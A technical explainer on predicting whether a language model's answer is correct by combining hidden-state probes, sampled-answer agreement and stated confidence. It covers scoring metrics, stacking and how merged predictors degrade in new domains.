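# Combining activation probes, sampled agreement and stated confidence to predict whether a language model's answer is correct

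## The three signals and how a correctness predictor is judged

A correctness predictor estimates whether a language model's answer to a question is right. It returns either a probability or a score that only ranks answers. People use it to decide which answers to show, withhold or send to a human for checking. They need it because a language model's wrong answers are about as fluent as its right ones.

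Most predictors start from one of three signals. The first is the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while producing each word, which a small classifier called a probe can use to predict correctness. The second is how much the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. The third is how confident the model says it is when asked. Each signal carries some information about correctness but fails in known ways, so an obvious idea is to combine them. It is still unclear whether the combined score can be trusted on kinds of questions that weren't used to build it.

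### Probes on hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer the token has a hidden state, a vector h of typically a few thousand numbers. A probe takes one such vector as input, so its builder must choose a token and a layer.

A probe usually reads the activations at the last token of the question, which gives a prediction before the model has written anything, or at the last token of the answer, which lets the probe take the answer into account. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. Most people choose the layer by searching. A common method, used in *LUMOS* (2026), is to train a separate probe on every layer and keep the layer that does best on questions set aside for that choice. The best layer varies a good deal between models. In *No Answer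 Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) chose layer 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The labels come from grading. The builder asks the model questions with known answers, marks each reply y = 1 if right and y = 0 if wrong, and stores the hidden state next to the mark. Logistic regression then looks for a weight vector w and a constant b that turn the hidden state into a probability:

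p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the results, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] plus a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The formula isn't specific to correctness, so the probe picks up whatever in the hidden state correlates with the marks. That could be how firmly the model has stored a fact or, as Kossen and colleagues suggest, the subject of the question, if the model does badly on one subject in the training set.

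Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an even simpler method. They average the hidden states for correctly answered questions and, separately, for wrongly answered ones. They then score a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the line from the wrong-answer average to the correct-answer average. The score ranks questions but is not a probability. The method needs few labels, as about 160 graded questions gave robust results and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

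### Sampled agreement

Asking the same question repeatedly only helps if the answers can vary, so the model has to pick its tokens with some randomness. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers this way. A second language model then compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" land together. The last step computes the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy:

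SE = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share of samples in group k. Suppose that of ten answers to a question about Australia's capital, seven mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that weights each answer by its token probabilities, and report that plain counting performs about as well.

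Entropy describes the whole set of samples, not individual answers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the share of samples that match a given answer, which is 0.7 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne. The two measures can rank questions differently. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, which is lower than the 0.80 above, but each answer's share is only 0.5, compared with 0.7 for Canberra.

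The main weakness is that entropy is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, and Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not catch such errors. The grouping can also go wrong. In one of their examples, samples giving the full date of a product launch were grouped separately from those giving only the year, so a correct answer got a high entropy.

### Stated confidence

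The third signal, stated confidence, takes one line in the prompt. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical wording: "Answer the question and provide your confidence (0–100)." The model might reply with an answer of 42 and a confidence of 80.

Models' stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In tests on GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period, Xiong and colleagues found most values between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B stated an average confidence of 98.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, but got 65% of them right. The same model was less extreme on trivia questions, with 68% confidence and 50% accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned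 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal prompt. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats this as a failure of measurement, because when nearly every answer has the same confidence value, the values can't be used to rank the answers, and no later correction can recover the ranking.

Results for newer and larger models are mixed. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) still finds strong clustering on round numbers in GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. In a chart-reading quiz from Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98, but their accuracies were 97% and 84%. Fable 5 was also 97% accurate, with an average confidence of only 89. The same stated confidence can therefore correspond to quite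 different accuracies in different models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), however, finds that Claude Opus 4.6 spreads its confidence values out and clearly separates right answers from wrong ones.

Crowding also limits the choice of cut-off. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), stated confidence on mathematics problems gave between 15 and 22 usable thresholds, while a score read from inside the model gave 372.

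### Token probability and P(True)

Two other signals are often used alongside these three. One is token probability, the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. Many researchers therefore average the log-probabilities instead of adding them. Even after averaging, token probability can be low when the model is certain of a fact, because the model may divide its probability among several ways of phrasing it. Token probability is also not a substitute for stated confidence. On some of the tasks in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than average token probability on the same answers.

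*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True) in a study of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and a request to classify the answer as (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were mostly near 50% and calibration was poor. Results on short answers improved when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. Farquhar and colleagues also include sampled answers in the prompt, along with up to 20 graded examples. With sampled answers in the prompt, P(True) already draws on their agreement, so a predictor that combines it with semantic entropy may count some of the same evidence twice.

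### What each signal costs

| Signal | Extra computation | Access needed | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | One forward pass at most | Hidden states | Hundreds to thousands |
| Sampled agreement | About ten more answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Text only | None |
| Stated confidence | One extra prompt, or a line in the original one | Text only | None |
| Token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities | None |
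| P(True) | One extra prompt, plus any sampled answers it lists | Probability of one token | None, or up to about 20 as examples |

A forward pass is a single run of text through the model. Generating an answer requires one for every token, so a probe adds very little computation. Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer, so they trained probes to predict it directly. Because of the requirements in the access column, research that uses probes relies heavily on small open models. Hidden states are available for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, but generally not for commercial ones.

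As a qualification to the last column, sampled agreement can rank answers without labels, but converting an entropy such as 0.80 into a probability that the answer is correct requires graded answers.

### Three ways to score a predictor

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a predictor's scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score does not change the AUROC.

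Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether the probabilities mean what they say. It sorts the predictions into bins, usually ten, takes the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², the squared difference between the predicted probability p and the actual outcome y. It depends on both ranking and calibration. Lower is better, and predicting 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25.

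Four answers, two right and two wrong, are enough to show how these come apart. The ECE column uses ten bins of equal width.

| Predictor | Scores for the right answers | Scores for the wrong answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

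Predictor A ranks answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it puts the average chance of being right at 97% when half the answers are wrong. Predictor B is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. Both problems occur with real models. Xiong and colleagues describe GPT-4 getting 93.6% of GSM8K right while stating 100% confidence every time. This gives an excellent ECE of 0.064, but the stated confidence can't be used to identify errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

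Kadavath and colleagues report a case like A. Using only trivia questions, they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. On arithmetic, this predictor's AUROC was 0.928, better than its 0.864 on trivia, but its Brier score was a poor 0.194. The Brier score improved to 0.042 once the training data included arithmetic and other tasks. Someone who moves a predictor to a new domain can repair poor calibration by using a modest set of graded answers from that domain to remap the scores, but fixing a poor ranking requires a better signal.

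Published figures can be hard to compare. Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Hobelsberger and colleagues use bins of equal width. Hobelsberger and colleagues also convert token probability to a 0–1 scale using the spread of values in the test set itself, so the ECE they report for it depends partly on that choice. Brier scores also depend on how often the model is right. If 90% of answers are correct, predicting 0.9 every time already gives a score of 0.09.

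### Three kinds of test

An in-domain test uses different questions from the same dataset to train and test a predictor. Same-task transfer tests the predictor on another dataset of the same kind, such as a second trivia set after training on the first. Cross-task transfer tests it on a different kind of task, such as mathematics after training on trivia.

The experiment by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues covers all of these, on six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on TriviaQA, a large trivia set, using the hidden state at the end of the question. AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 in-domain and 0.73 to 0.88 on questions asking which country a city is in, so the probes transferred well within the same task. On GSM8K it fell to between 0.50 and 0.60. Probes trained on each dataset's own questions did decently, so the hidden states for GSM8K probably contained the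 information, but not along the direction learned from trivia. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) summarizes earlier work with similar findings. But a change of task does not always prevent transfer, since the trivia-trained probes scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2.

The same experiment shows how little an in-domain result can prove. For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the questions alone. It beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models but lost to it on the city questions for all six, where its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.71. The classifier had presumably learned which kinds of trivia questions these models get wrong, which helps as long as the kind of question stays the same. A predictor that combines many inputs has more chances to learn such patterns, and doing so will raise its score on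 an in-domain test.

### Why the best single signal is the comparison that matters

A merged score has to beat the best single signal on the same test data, since a user could drop the weaker signals and keep that one. It will nearly always beat the weakest signal, and often the average of the signals, but neither result is enough to justify merging.

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested CoCoA on Llama 3.2 3B. CoCoA multiplies a token-probability term by a measure of disagreement among ten sampled answers. On GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.786, far above the 0.548 of stated confidence but below the 0.838 of token probability alone. On the other three datasets, CoCoA gained at most about 0.014 over token probability and required ten extra answers per question. It had a lower ECE than token probability on three of the four datasets, so a user who needs probabilities might still prefer it.

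This standard is demanding because the best signal is only known after the test and changes from one setting to the next. Across 30 combinations of tasks and older open models, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.687 for a probe. For Llama 3.3 70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that stated confidence beat the trivia-trained probe on simple sums (0.913 to 0.835) but lost to it on the city questions (0.694 to 0.880). A combined score that came close to the best signal in each new domain would be useful even if it never came first, because nobody would have to know in advance which signal would be best.

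## Ways of merging signals, and how a merged score can fail in a new domain

Signals can be merged either with a formula chosen in advance or with a combiner fitted to graded answers. A formula needs no labels, so it can't pick up quirks of a training set, but it also can't learn which signals deserve more weight. A fitted combiner can learn this, but its weights reflect the domain of the graded answers and may not suit a new one.

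### Formulas that need no graded answers

BSDetector is an early example of a formula. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, designed it for models that return only text. They tested it on two OpenAI models of the time, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The score is a weighted average of agreement O and the model's assessment of its own answer S:

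C = βO + (1 − β)S, with β = 0.7

To get O, they take one answer with the randomness turned off, then sample five more with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Each sample scores 0.8s + 0.2r, where s is one minus a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the sample contradicts the original answer, and r is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. O is the average of the five scores. For S, they ask the model twice whether its answer is correct, and count "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. They avoided a 0–100 scale because the replies were nearly always above 90.

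Suppose four samples match the original answer and one flatly contradicts it, so that O = 0.8. If the model replies "correct" and then "not sure", S = 0.75 and C = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.79. (Anyone reimplementing this should note that the paper describes β as reflecting trust in the self-assessment, although in the formula it multiplies agreement.)

These are the AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. SVAMP is another set of maths word problems, and CSQA tests common sense.

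| Dataset | Basic sampling alone | Self-assessment alone | BSDetector without step-by-step prompt | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

The large gains over both baselines may not come entirely from merging. The sampling baseline leaves out the step-by-step prompt and the exact-match term, so the table doesn't show how BSDetector's own agreement score performs alone. Without the step-by-step prompt, the merged score on GSM8K is barely above self-assessment. Much of the gain there probably comes from checking a quick answer against more careful ones, which improves the agreement signal whether or not it is merged with another. On the other three datasets, the merged score without the prompt is still 0.04 to 0.10 above the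 better baseline.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on three newer open-weight models that write out long reasoning before answering: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their score weights agreement and stated confidence equally. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and stated confidence is averaged over those samples. The AUROCs below are averages over the three models and 17 tasks.

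| Task group | Samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Humanities | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

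In every group, merging with two samples did better on average than either signal did with eight. This is partly because two samples either agree or don't, so agreement sorts the questions into only two sets, and stated confidence can then rank the questions within each set. Ties can't be the whole explanation, though, since the merged score still led by 0.04 to 0.07 with eight samples. The same equal weights worked across all 17 tasks without being fitted to any of them, which is fairly good evidence that these two signals can complement each other without dataset-specific cues.

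Another option is to use stated confidence to weight the votes. Xiong and colleagues have the model state a confidence C_i with each sampled answer, and score an answer Y by its share of the total confidence:

C(Y) = (sum of C_i over samples that answer Y) / (sum of C_i over all samples)

If three of five samples answer Canberra with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and two answer Sydney with 0.6 and 0.5, plain agreement gives Canberra 0.6 and the weighted version gives it 2.6/3.7, or 0.70. But when all the samples agree, the weighted score is 1 however low the confidences are, because the numerator and denominator are equal. The scheme therefore misses a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample, even if it states 20% confidence each time. A weighted average like BSDetector's would at least lower the score.

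In tests on GPT-4 with five samples, the weighted score had a higher AUROC than plain agreement on five of six datasets, including 0.844 against 0.563 on business ethics. On GSM8K it scored 0.410, worse than guessing, while plain agreement scored 0.844. Both methods averaged 0.669. So a formula with no fitted weights can still fail badly on one kind of task. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) still uses the scheme as a point of comparison.

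Weighting votes by confidence helps only if the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, point out that ordinary tests don't measure this. A model could be perfectly calibrated while stating 95% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one. All its votes on each question would then have equal weight.

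Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open-weight models of 2 to 123 billion parameters. Stated confidence on a 0–100 scale had the best Brier score of four confidence measures, after rescaling. But given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, it was higher for the right one only 56% of the time, compared with 62% for P(True). They use a weighted vote to choose an answer, not to score one. Each vote has a weight proportional to exp(c/T), where c is the confidence and T is a setting called the temperature. Ten votes weighted by P(True) were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted votes on average, while ten weighted by stated confidence matched 14.4. They tuned T for each model and confidence measure because the measures have different scales. P(True) values, for instance, lie close together, so they need a low T to spread them out. The tuning questions came from the same four datasets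 as the test questions, so this is an in-domain result.

CoCoA multiplies its two signals. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, define the uncertainty of an answer as

U = u × (1/M) Σ (1 − s_i)

Here s_i is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the answer and the i-th of M samples, and u is an uncertainty based on token probability, such as 1 − p or −log p. The prediction-rejection ratio used to score CoCoA measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers rises as up to half of the answers are rejected, most uncertain first. Random rejection gives 0 and perfect rejection gives 1. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question-answering datasets, CoCoA scored 0.454, against 0.437 for disagreement alone and 0.381 for token probability averaged over length. On summaries, disagreement alone was almost useless at 0.024, but CoCoA still scored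 0.387, slightly above the 0.369 of token probability. Multiplying the signals therefore worked well on summaries even though one of them was poor, but the gains over the best single signal are small, as they were when Hobelsberger and colleagues tested CoCoA on Llama 3.2 3B.

Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two terms, which worked less well. They think a sum underemphasizes the interaction between the terms. Scale may also be a factor. For a long answer, −log p can exceed 20, while disagreement is never above 1, so the sum mostly follows token probability. A product doesn't have this problem, because multiplying u by ten multiplies every score by ten and leaves the order unchanged. Like the weighted vote, though, it can't flag a wrong answer that all the samples match, because U is then zero.

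CoCoA Light, a version that takes less compute, uses a small neural network to predict the disagreement from the hidden states of a middle layer. Training the network requires sampled answers but no grades. CoCoA Light scored 0.445 on the same question-answering datasets, only slightly worse than the full version.

### Stacking

A correctness probe needs graded answers anyway, and the same answers can be used to fit the weights of a combiner. The usual method is stacking, which Wolpert introduced in 1992. Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, set out the procedure for classifiers in general. With a probe, semantic entropy and stated confidence as the inputs, it works as follows:

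1. Split the graded questions into ten parts.
2. Train a probe on nine parts and use it to score the questions in the tenth. Repeat this until every question has a score from a probe that did not train on it.
3. Make a row for each question, containing its probe score z₁, semantic entropy z₂, stated confidence z₃ and grade y.
4. Fit the combiner to these rows. If it is a logistic regression, p = σ(a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₃z₃).
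5. Train a final probe on all the graded questions, for use on new ones.
6. Run the finished predictor on a fresh set of graded questions, and remap its output if the probabilities don't match the observed accuracy.

The last step is an addition to Ting and Witten's procedure. It is useful here because the final probe was trained on more data than the ten temporary ones, so its scores may be spread differently from the scores used to fit the combiner.

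Step 2 is easy to get wrong. A hidden state may have 4,000 numbers, and a builder may have only 1,000 graded questions. With more weights than questions, a logistic regression can usually separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the grades are randomly shuffled. The probe's scores on its own training questions therefore look nearly perfect, even if it predicts poorly on new questions. A combiner fitted to those scores will rely almost entirely on the probe, because agreement looks mediocre by comparison. *Max-Margin Stacking and Sparse Regularization for Linear Classifier Combination and Selection* (2011) warns about the same kind of overfitting. Semantic entropy and stated confidence don't need this precaution, because neither involves training on the grades.

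A simpler alternative is to split the questions once, training the probe on one part and the combiner on the other, as in *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021). This takes less computation but leaves fewer graded questions for each stage.

Ting and Witten stacked a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on ten datasets, and compared the results with the best single classifier, chosen by cross-validation on the training data. A linear combiner had a lower error rate than that classifier on nine datasets and tied on the tenth, provided its inputs were probabilities rather than yes-or-no predictions. Three more flexible combiners did worse overall. The linear combiner's improvement was statistically significant on the four largest datasets, which suggests that stacking benefits from plenty of labelled data.

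All of those tests were in-domain. On a vowel-recognition dataset, the combiner gave most of the weight to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 22.7% and 51.0% for the other two. That weighting was sensible for vowels, but the weights are constants, so they would stay the same on new data even if nearest-neighbour no longer worked.

### Putting everything into one classifier

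Stacking merges the signals late, after the probe has reduced the hidden state to one number. A builder can also merge them early, by appending semantic entropy and stated confidence to the hidden state's 4,000 numbers and training one classifier on all 4,002.

The advantage of this approach is that the classifier can learn a direction in the hidden states that adds information beyond agreement, whereas a separately trained probe may use its capacity on information that agreement already provides.

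The drawback is that the classifier can easily give the two scalar signals too little weight. If the hidden states alone can fit all the training grades, adding the scalars can't improve the fit, which is the same problem that step 2 of stacking avoids. The usual penalty on large weights can make this worse. Suppose 50 hidden-state values all contain the same cue. The classifier can give each a weight of 0.02, for a total weight of 1, and the sum of the squared weights is only 0.02. Relying equally on one scalar signal requires a single weight of 1, which makes the penalty 50 times as large. If the scalars' values are numerically small, the penalty is larger still, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. Putting all inputs on the same scale fixes this last problem but not the others, and in at least one experiment on real hidden states, the learned weights strongly favoured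 the hidden states.

*Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* describes an intermediate version in which the combiner gets the original features as well as the first-stage models' predictions. With a probe, the combiner would again receive the thousands of inputs that late merging had reduced to one, although the builder could use feature selection to cut their number.

### How much two signals can gain

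Statisticians who combine medical test results have worked out how much a second signal can add, and the same mathematics applies here. Suppose each of two signals is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, both among right answers and among wrong answers. Both signals have a mean of 0 among wrong answers. Their means among right answers are d₁ and d₂, called the separations. Let r be the correlation between the signals within each group.

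A combiner with weights w₁ and w₂ raises the average score of right answers above that of wrong answers by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. The variance within each group is w₁² + w₂² + 2r·w₁w₂. Measured in standard deviations, the separation of the merged score is therefore

separation = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2r·w₁w₂)

Now pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random. The difference between their scores, in the same units, is normal, with a mean equal to the separation and a variance of 2, since each score contributes 1. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

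AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) gives a general form of this result that holds for any fixed weights.

The best weights are proportional to d₁ − r·d₂ and d₂ − r·d₁. Substituting them into the formula for the separation gives

best separation = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂) / (1 − r²))

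*Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for pairs of blood markers, and *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proves it for any number of signals. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that under these assumptions the best weighted sum also beats every nonlinear rule, so a more complicated combiner can't help.

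The table shows the best possible AUROC for two pairs of signals. In both, the stronger signal has an AUROC of 0.76 by itself.

| Correlation r | d₁ = 1, d₂ = 1 | d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Combining two equally good signals gains 0.08 if their errors are unrelated and only 0.03 at a correlation of 0.5. In the second column, the weaker signal adds nothing at 0.5, where its best weight is zero. The gain rises at 0.9 because when two signals share most of their noise, the combiner can subtract that noise from the stronger signal by giving the weaker one a negative weight. Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues also find that positive correlation can help slightly when the markers differ in strength.

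Real signals aren't normally distributed. Agreement among ten samples takes only a few values, and stated confidence bunches near the top of its scale. Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues got similar trends in simulations with skewed distributions, so the table is probably a fair guide to the direction of the effects, if not their exact size. The correlation r is measured within each group, right answers and wrong answers separately. Two signals with separations of 1 and no shared noise still have a correlation of 0.2 across all answers if half the answers are right, because both rise when the answer is right. Correlations computed over all answers can make two useful signals look more redundant than they are.

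### When the probe stops working

Suppose the probe and sampled agreement each have a separation of 1 in the training domain, and the combiner weights them equally. In a new domain, agreement works as well as before, but the probe's separation drops to 0. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained probes came close to this on GSM8K. With the weights still equal, the combined score's separation is 1/√(2 + 2r).

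| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged score, training domain | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Merged score, new domain | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Agreement alone, either domain | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Probe alone, new domain | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The merged score is worse than agreement alone because the probe now contributes only noise but still gets half the weight. The merged score is even worse at r = 0.5, where the noise in the two signals tends to have the same sign and so adds up.

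In the last row of the table, the AUROC in the new domain is 0.50 for the probe, 0.69 for the merged score and 0.76 for agreement alone. Someone who compared the merged score only with the probe might wrongly conclude that merging makes predictors more robust.

With equal weights, merging beats agreement alone only if the probe's separation in the new domain is above √(2 + 2r) − 1, which corresponds to a probe AUROC of about 0.62 at r = 0 and 0.70 at r = 0.5. A probe with an AUROC between 0.50 and that threshold still contains some information about correctness, but adding it at its old weight makes the merged score worse than agreement alone.

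A probe that is stronger in the training domain makes the drop larger. If its separation there is 1.5, the best weights are 1.5 to 1 at r = 0, and the merged AUROC is 0.90. In a new domain where the probe is useless, the merged AUROC falls to 0.65. A high AUROC in the training domain can therefore be a sign of a larger possible drop in a new one.

The same formula gives the loss in AUROC from fitting the combiner to the probe's own training questions. Suppose the probe's true separation is 1, but on those questions it appears to be 4, an AUROC of 0.998. At r = 0, the combiner then weights the probe four times as heavily as agreement. On new questions from the same domain, the AUROC is 0.80 instead of 0.84, a loss that would be easy to overlook. In the domain where the probe fails, the AUROC is 0.57 instead of 0.69.

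A merged score can get worse in a new domain even when both of its signals stay as strong as before. For the pair with separations of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, subtracting the weaker signal gave an AUROC of 0.83. If the noise is no longer shared in the new domain (r = 0), the subtraction removes useful information and adds noise. The AUROC then drops to 0.64, while the stronger signal alone still has 0.76. Forbidding negative weights would prevent this. Ting and Witten found that this restriction made almost no difference to in-domain accuracy, so it may be a worthwhile precaution, although it gives up the gain from subtraction when the correlation does hold.

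With enough graded answers from the new domain, a builder could refit the weights so that the merged score does at least as well as the better signal alone. But that would no longer test transfer, and the builder would need graded answers for every new domain.

### Changes of scale and of base rate

AUROC ignores the scale of a single signal, which is one reason Del and colleagues chose it for comparing agreement with stated confidence. But scale matters when a combiner adds signals together. Suppose the probe's scores become three times as spread out in a new domain, for right and wrong answers alike. The probe's own AUROC is unchanged, but the combiner in effect gives the probe three times its intended weight. For two uncorrelated signals with separations of 1, the merged AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.81. If the probe is also useless in the new domain, the merged AUROC is 0.59, compared with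 0.69 if its scale is unchanged.

The format of the questions alone can change a signal's range. The entropy of ten free-form answers can be as high as 2.30, but on a multiple-choice question with four options it can't exceed about 1.4. A weight fitted to entropies from trivia questions will therefore give disagreement less influence on a multiple-choice test. The builder can correct for much of this without grading any answers, by running a batch of questions from the new domain and rescaling each signal to its earlier average and spread. A constant shift in one signal does less harm, at least in a weighted sum, because it moves all the scores equally and keeps their order.

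A change in the base rate, the share of answers that are right, mainly affects calibration. If the signals are distributed as before among right answers and among wrong answers, they provide the same evidence and rank answers the same way, and only the starting odds change. Suppose a builder fits a combiner where the model gets 80% of questions right, then uses it where the model gets 40% right. If an answer's signals are equally typical of right and wrong answers, its probability of being right should equal the base rate, which is now 0.40, but the combiner still gives it 0.80.

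For a logistic combiner, the builder can correct for the change in accuracy by adjusting the constant a. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.41, so the builder lowers a by 1.79 and leaves the other weights unchanged. This requires only an estimate of the model's accuracy in the new domain, which a small graded sample can provide. In practice, lower accuracy often means harder questions, and adjusting the constant isn't enough if these also change how the signals are distributed, as they may.

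Base rates can also affect AUROC when a test pools several domains. If a model gets 90% of trivia questions right and 40% of mathematics questions, a predictor that only distinguishes the two subjects and scores trivia higher will rank many right answers above wrong ones. Its pooled AUROC could be well above 0.5 even if it can't separate right from wrong answers within either subject, so a test of transfer should report each domain separately.

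## Whether the three signals carry different information

Combining the signals helps most when they are wrong about different answers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured all three signals on the same questions to check how much they overlap. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and registered their hypotheses and pass marks before running the experiment.

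The questions came from six sets. Three tested factual recall, with one set on popular subjects and one on obscure subjects from PopQA, and a set of harder questions from SimpleQA. The other three tested reasoning, with one set from GSM8K and two from the easier and harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each combination of a model and a question set, called a cell, had 500 questions: 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. All the tests were therefore in-domain, with training and test questions drawn from the same set.

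### Resolution on 842 shared questions

Ghosh and colleagues had the models state their confidence by picking one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and converted the labels to fixed probabilities. They measured agreement over ten samples. Their probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers calibrated the signals within each cell and compared them on the 842 test questions from ten cells that had all three signals. The models got 28% of these questions right.

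| Signal | Resolution | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled agreement | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.147 |
| Probe | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.152 |
| Stated confidence | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.171 |

Resolution measures how well a predictor sorts questions into groups with different accuracies. It puts the predictions into bins, as ECE does, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the overall accuracy ȳ:

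resolution = Σ (n_b / n) × (accuracy_b − ȳ)²

Resolution ranges from 0, for a predictor that gives every question the average accuracy (ȳ = 28%), to ȳ(1 − ȳ), or 0.202 here, for a perfect predictor. The Brier score is roughly 0.202, minus the resolution, plus a penalty for poor calibration. Agreement has the worst ECE of the three signals but the best Brier score, because its higher resolution outweighs the calibration penalty.

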